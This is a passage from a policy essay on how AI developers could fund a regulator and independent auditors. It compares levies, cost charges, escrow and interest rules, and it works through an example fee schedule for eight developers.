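Developers should pay a levy when it is due, even if they dispute it, but a cost charge only when the finding of violation is final. A regulator that pays its staff from a levy cannot wait years for an appeal to finish. The developer will also usually owe some levy even if it wins, which was one of the General Court's reasons for letting the Commission keep TikTok's money. A cost charge is different because a developer that gets the finding overturned owes nothing, and the regulator should not have been relying on the money.

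A fee schedule needs to provide for interest whether developers pay a disputed charge before or after the appeal. Suppose a developer pays a $4 million charge and wins its appeal two years later. At 5 per cent simple interest, a refund of only the $4 million leaves it $400,000 worse off. If it instead keeps the money during the appeal, loses, and owes no interest, it gains $400,000, even if it knew the appeal was hopeless.

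An escrow account, from which neither side can withdraw money until the case ends, solves both problems. The winner takes the $4 million and any return it has earned. The account also protects the state if the developer goes bankrupt during the appeal. A bank guarantee could serve the same purpose for a company that may be short of cash. An American federal agency might still need a court judgment before demanding either, given the Supreme Court's ruling on the FCC's fines.

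Interest on a disputed fee should compensate the winner without punishing the loser for going to court. When platforms pay late, the EU charges them interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's refinancing rate. That premium is reasonable for a company that ignores its bill, but a developer with an arguable defence should pay only ordinary interest.

A developer that appeals in good faith and loses should not have to pay the regulator's costs for the appeal. If an investigation cost $4 million and the appeal cost the regulator another $1 million, the developer would owe $4 million if it had appealed in good faith and $5 million if it had no real case. Some guilty developers will fight for longer under this rule, but it protects innocent ones.

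### Who holds the money and picks the auditor

Brundage and colleagues list four sources of money for auditors besides philanthropy and direct payment by developers: insurers, a pool run by the regulator, an industry levy run by a trade body or an independent organisation, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work. A government could also combine these sources. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an auditor then has less reason to please the developer.

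An insurer has a good reason to want an accurate audit, since it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But it cares only about losses that its policy covers. Suppose a policy pays up to $200 million, and an audit would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The audit is worth $10 million a year to society but only $200,000 a year to the insurer. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle quickly whether insurers can exclude AI risks, and to require AI companies that sell to the government to have explicit cover.

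A regulator's pool has no such limit. Its main weakness is that officials may choose an auditor for political reasons, or prefer one that finds many violations if the agency keeps the resulting charges. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would reduce both risks once there are enough qualified auditors.

An industry body could probably act faster than a government and would know more about the technology. But with only eight developers, the companies that funded the body would easily dominate it. An independent organisation would be better, provided the developers did not appoint its board.

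Business customers such as banks and hospitals want reliable models, but each would prefer someone else to pay for the audit. They also have little reason to pay for checks on models that developers use only internally.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to expanding AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy could, in some cases, support a substantial expansion. If developers had combined revenues of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise $50 million, enough to employ 250 people at $200,000 each in a field that has only a few hundred specialists today.

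Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. The accounting board is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Copying the board would leave that auditee-pays model in place, so an AI version should also assign the auditors and pay them from the pool.

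### A worked schedule

Suppose a regulator with a $20 million annual budget supervises eight developers. It collects the whole budget through the levy, because it cannot count on finding a violator. During the year it spends $4 million investigating one of the developers, proves a violation and bills that developer for the $4 million. The regulator needs another $20 million the next year but subtracts this payment, so the levy on all eight developers totals $16 million.

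The table uses made-up revenues that add up to $100 billion and stay the same in both years. D's bills for the first year include the cost charge.

| Developer | Assumed revenue | Equal shares, first year | Equal shares, second year | Revenue shares, first year | Revenue shares, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40bn | $2.5m | $2m | $8m | $6.4m |
| B | $20bn | $2.5m | $2m | $4m | $3.2m |
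| C | $15bn | $2.5m | $2m | $3m | $2.4m |
| D (violator) | $10bn | $6.5m | $2m | $6m | $1.6m |
| E | $8bn | $2.5m | $2m | $1.6m | $1.28m |
| F | $4bn | $2.5m | $2m | $0.8m | $0.64m |
| G | $2bn | $2.5m | $2m | $0.4m | $0.32m |
| H | $1bn | $2.5m | $2m | $0.2m | $0.16m |
| Total | $100bn | $24m | $16m | $24m | $16m |

For most developers, how the levy is divided matters much more than D's charge. Moving from equal shares to revenue shares adds $5.5 million to A's first-year bill and cuts H's by $2.3 million.

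Under equal shares, D pays $8.5 million over the two years, compared with $5 million if there were no cost charge. The $4 million charge therefore costs D only $3.5 million, because D gets an eighth of it back as a credit. Under revenue shares, a larger violator gets more back. D gets back $400,000, but if A had been the violator, it would have got back $1.6 million, and the charge would have cost it only $2.4 million.

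The regulator should therefore give the credit only to the other seven. Under equal shares they would each save about $571,000 in the second year, and D would pay $9 million over the two years.

If a court overturns the finding, D should owe only its levy. This is easy to arrange if the $4 million is still in escrow and nobody has received a credit. D gets the money back with interest, and all eight developers pay the ordinary levy in both years. The whole group then covers the cost of the investigation, so under equal shares D still pays $500,000 towards it, as well as paying its own lawyers, even though nothing was proved against it.

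If the regulator has already credited the money to all eight developers, it has to raise that money again. After two years at 5 per cent simple interest, the regulator owes D $4.4 million. Dividing this equally adds $550,000 to every developer's next bill, including D's. Each developer saved $500,000 earlier, so its net loss is only $50,000, but H might struggle with an unexpected bill. If one developer has closed in the meantime, the others will have to cover its share. The regulator can avoid these problems by crediting no one until D has no appeals left.
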